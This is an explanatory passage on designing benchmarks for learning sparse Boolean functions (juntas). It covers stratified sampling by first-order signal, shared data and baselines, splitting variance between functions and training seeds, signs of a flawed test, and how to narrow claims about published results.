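Even a correct generator can produce functions of very different difficulty from the same settings. Geneticists test search algorithms on simulated diseases caused by *epistasis*, or interactions between genes. In the hardest kind of model, a set of genetic variants predicts the disease but no smaller subset does, as with the variables of a parity. In *Predicting the difficulty of pure, strict, epistatic models* (2012), Urbanowicz, Kiralis and colleagues used their generator *GAMETES* (2012) to draw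 up to 100,000 such models with identical settings. They ranked the models by a difficulty score computed from each model's table of disease probabilities, then kept the easiest and the hardest. Across simulated datasets from two-variant models, this score predicted an exhaustive search's success better than heritability did, with a rank correlation of 0.86 compared with 0.78.

The number of interacting variants also mattered. SURF, a filter and one of the three algorithms tested, found some two-variant models but no three-variant models. The difficulty score also predicted the success of the other two algorithms, even though it comes from SURF's scoring rule.

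When k is 3 or 4, a benchmark can cover every function instead of sampling. The 65,536 tables on four variables fall into only 222 types if we ignore the order of the variables and any negation of inputs or output. Testing one table of each type and weighting the result by the number of tables in that type gives the average over all tables. This shortcut works only if the method treats all variables alike and both bit values alike. A method that breaks ties by position or defaults to "false" has to be tested on all the tables.

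### Five variables among fifty

For larger k the designer has to sample, and a small uniform sample will almost certainly miss the rare functions. Suppose the claim is that a method finds relevant variables even when no single input predicts the label, with n = 50 and k = 5. About 0.073% of the truth tables have no first-order signal, so the chance that 20 uniform draws include at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.00073)²⁰ ≈ 1.5%

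Raising this chance to 95% takes about 4,100 draws, and even then the sample would contain only about three such tables. Similarly, Gent and colleagues looked for exceptionally hard random satisfiability formulas and found none with 1,000 draws per setting, then none with 10,000. They found some with 100,000, in an experiment that took a month.

*Stratified* sampling avoids this by dividing the functions into groups and drawing a chosen number from each. For five variables, four groups cover nearly everything:

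| Group | Share of uniform draws | What a learner needs to do |
|---|---|---|
| Every variable has first-order signal | 59% | Check each variable once |
| Leap 1, but some variables have no first-order signal | 41% | Split the data on variables already found |
| Leap 2 or more, with some first-order signal | under 0.1% | Search jointly after an easy start |
| No first-order signal | 0.07% | Search jointly from the beginning |

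Sixty functions per group is a reasonable number. If a method solves all 60, we can be 95% confident that it fails on less than 5% of that group. If we tested only 20 and it solved them all, the failure rate could still be as high as 14%.

A program can fill the last group by drawing uniform tables and keeping the ones that qualify, which takes about 82,000 draws for 60 functions. At k = 8 this would take about 12 billion draws, so constructing the functions directly is easier. Nearly all the tables in the last group have leap 2. The design therefore also needs the parity of five variables, which has leap 5, and a small version of Blum's challenge function, with parity on two variables and majority on three, which has leap 3. Majority and AND of five variables provide easy and unbalanced cases for comparison.

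The benchmark should report a separate score for each group. If a method is perfect on the first two groups and at chance on the last two, its average score is 99.9% when the groups are weighted by their share of uniform draws, but 75% when they are weighted equally. The first average estimates performance on uniform random tables, while the second depends on how the designer chose the groups.

### Shared data and simple baselines

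Every method should receive the same functions and the same training examples. Suppose two methods' scores each have a standard deviation of 10 points across functions, and their correlation is 0.8. The difference between the scores has a standard deviation of 6.3 points on shared functions and 14.1 on separately drawn ones, so sharing reduces the number of functions needed for the same precision by a factor of five. Ghoukasian and Kratsios shared targets, training sets and test sets among their methods.

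Three sample sizes would separate the abilities in this design. With 250 examples, the data will probably cover all 32 rows of the truth table, but single-variable correlation is still unreliable on a typical random table. With 2,000, correlation works on a typical table and exhaustive search works on every function. With 16,000, correlation can detect any nonzero first-order coefficient of a five-variable function. Making the 250-example set the first 250 examples of both larger sets removes one source of chance differences between sizes.

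The baselines should include a constant guess, correlation with splitting, and Gaussian elimination. They serve the same purpose as the random guesses in the satisfiability example. If correlation with splitting solves a group of functions, a method's success on that group is not evidence of joint search. If Gaussian elimination solves the group, the targets are parities. Exhaustive search should also be included, since it takes little computation at this size and shows whether the data contain the answer.

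After the main comparison, the designer can change one setting at a time, such as 10% label noise or 100 inputs, while keeping the functions fixed. Gent and colleagues changed a search algorithm and its variable-ordering rule together, and credited the algorithm with effects that came from the ordering. The designer can change k without changing the degree profile by using random decision trees with a fixed number of levels.

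However, changing one factor at a time can miss interactions. Label noise hardly alters the ranking of methods on random tables but can reverse it on parities, so a test of noise on one family could find little effect or a large one, depending on the family. The designer should test every combination of noise level, target family and sample size, because we know that these interact.

### Functions and training seeds

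A score can vary because the functions differ or because training on the same function gives different results. The second kind comes from the random training examples and, for a network, its starting weights. To separate them, the designer needs several training runs, or seeds, on each function. With F functions and R seeds per function, the variance of the average score is

(variance between functions)/F + (variance between seeds)/(F · R)

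Running more seeds on each instance reduces only the error that comes from variation between seeds. *Black-Box Combinatorial Optimization with Order-Invariant Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses 10 problem instances with 10 restarts each and reports the average of the 100 runs. If the standard deviation were 10 points between instances and 10 points between restarts on the same instance, the average from such a design would have a standard error of about 3.3 points. Treating the 100 runs as independent would understate it as about 1.4 points.

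One seed on each of 100 functions would be the best use of 100 runs for estimating the average, but it can't separate variation between functions from variation between training runs. Ghoukasian and Kratsios drew a new function for each of their 20 seeds, so their standard deviations combine the two. On eight variables among 23 inputs, their trained ReLU network averaged 93.2% with a standard deviation of 12.2 points. Fifteen perfect runs and five at about 73% would give almost exactly these figures, but so would other combinations. We also can't tell from the summary whether the bad runs came from difficult functions or unlucky training.

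An average can also hide whether failures depend on the function or the seed. Suppose one learner always solves the same half of the functions and scores 50% on the rest, while another solves every function on a random half of its seeds and scores 50% on the others. Both average 75% and produce the same histogram of scores across runs, but a table of functions against seeds separates them. With five seeds per function, the first learner gets the same result on all five for every function, while the second does so for about one function in 16. Restarting with a new seed therefore helps only the second learner, which solves a given function within five attempts 97% of the time.

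*Evaluating Las Vegas Algorithms* (2013) criticises tests of randomised solvers on similar grounds. Researchers often use a lot of computation to get stable means and standard deviations without asking whether those statistics suit the question. Gent and colleagues recommend reporting the minimum, median and maximum as well. A junta benchmark should also report how many functions were solved in each group, because one of their own problems took a week when most took seconds, and graphs of the median did not show that such problems existed.

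### Recognising a flawed test

Four common failures leave traces in the results:

| Failure | Sign in the data | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A function depends on fewer than k variables | Some chosen variable has zero influence, and even exhaustive search "misses" it | Recompute the relevant variables or draw again |
| Output bias inflates accuracy | A constant guess scores nearly as well, and the method names few correct variables | Report the constant guess and score the variables separately |
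| The method's projection size equals k | Accuracy jumps when the size reaches k | Test sizes below and above k |
| Researchers tuned the method on the test family | Accuracy drops on a family that nobody used for tuning | Tune on separate draws and hold back a whole family |

Blum describes a procedure that uses any learner that clearly beats a constant guess to find relevant variables. The designer replaces the first input bit in every example with a random bit and retrains, then replaces the first two, and so on. When the learner stops beating the constant guess, the bit newly replaced in that run is relevant. With 50 inputs this takes at most 51 training runs. A learner whose accuracy comes only from output bias doesn't beat the constant guess even before any bits are replaced.

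The projection size in the table is the number of variables a method can use at once, such as MACCHIATO's K. A paper that reports results only for a projection size of k has given the method the number of relevant variables.

A training time limit tuned on uniformly random truth tables may stop a network too early on parities. Each method should get the same tuning budget.

A generator that works at one problem size may fail at another. *Random constraint satisfaction* (Gent, MacIntyre and colleagues, 2001) examined standard ways of drawing random constraint problems, which ask for values that satisfy many restrictions at once. As the problems grow, these methods make nearly all of them trivially insoluble. According to the lecture slides *Problems with Random Problems*, more than 40 papers over five years had used the four flawed models, though few experiments at typical sizes were affected.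 Methods for drawing random juntas can fail in the same way. A DNF formula with five terms of three variables is false on about half of all inputs, but one with five terms of eight variables is false on 98%.

### Three claims rewritten

The draws in Ghoukasian and Kratsios's most favourable setting support a narrow statement: "On uniformly random truth tables of eight variables among 15 inputs, with 1,000 clean examples, the circuit learner averaged 99.3% when its projection size equalled the number of relevant variables. A trained ReLU network with the same layer widths averaged 72.7%." A reader who saw only this setting might conclude that circuit learning beats neural networks on Boolean functions in general. Ghoukasian and Kratsios don't claim this, and they stress that the result depends on how well their method's assumptions match the target.

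The claim "Transformers can learn sparse Boolean functions and LSTMs can't" would need narrowing if its only evidence were the ten random juntas that Bhattamishra and colleagues tested. It should then read, "With 10% label noise, transformers learned all ten uniformly random functions of five fixed positions among 50 bits, while LSTMs struggled to pass 75% accuracy." Ten such draws have less than a 1% chance of including a function without first-order signal. The separate tests on parities and majorities justify naming those families too, but the positions were still fixed.

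How far a designer can claim that a method "finds variables that matter only jointly" depends on the functions it was tested on. If the method succeeds on all 20 uniform tables, the designer can write: "The method found every relevant variable in 20 uniformly random functions of five variables among 50, a class in which correlation with splitting almost always succeeds given enough data." If it also succeeds on all 60 functions in the group with no first-order signal, the designer can add: "It also did so in 60 functions where no single variable predicts the label, nearly all of which can be learned two variables at a time." To claim that the method finds five variables at once, the designer would need the results on parity.
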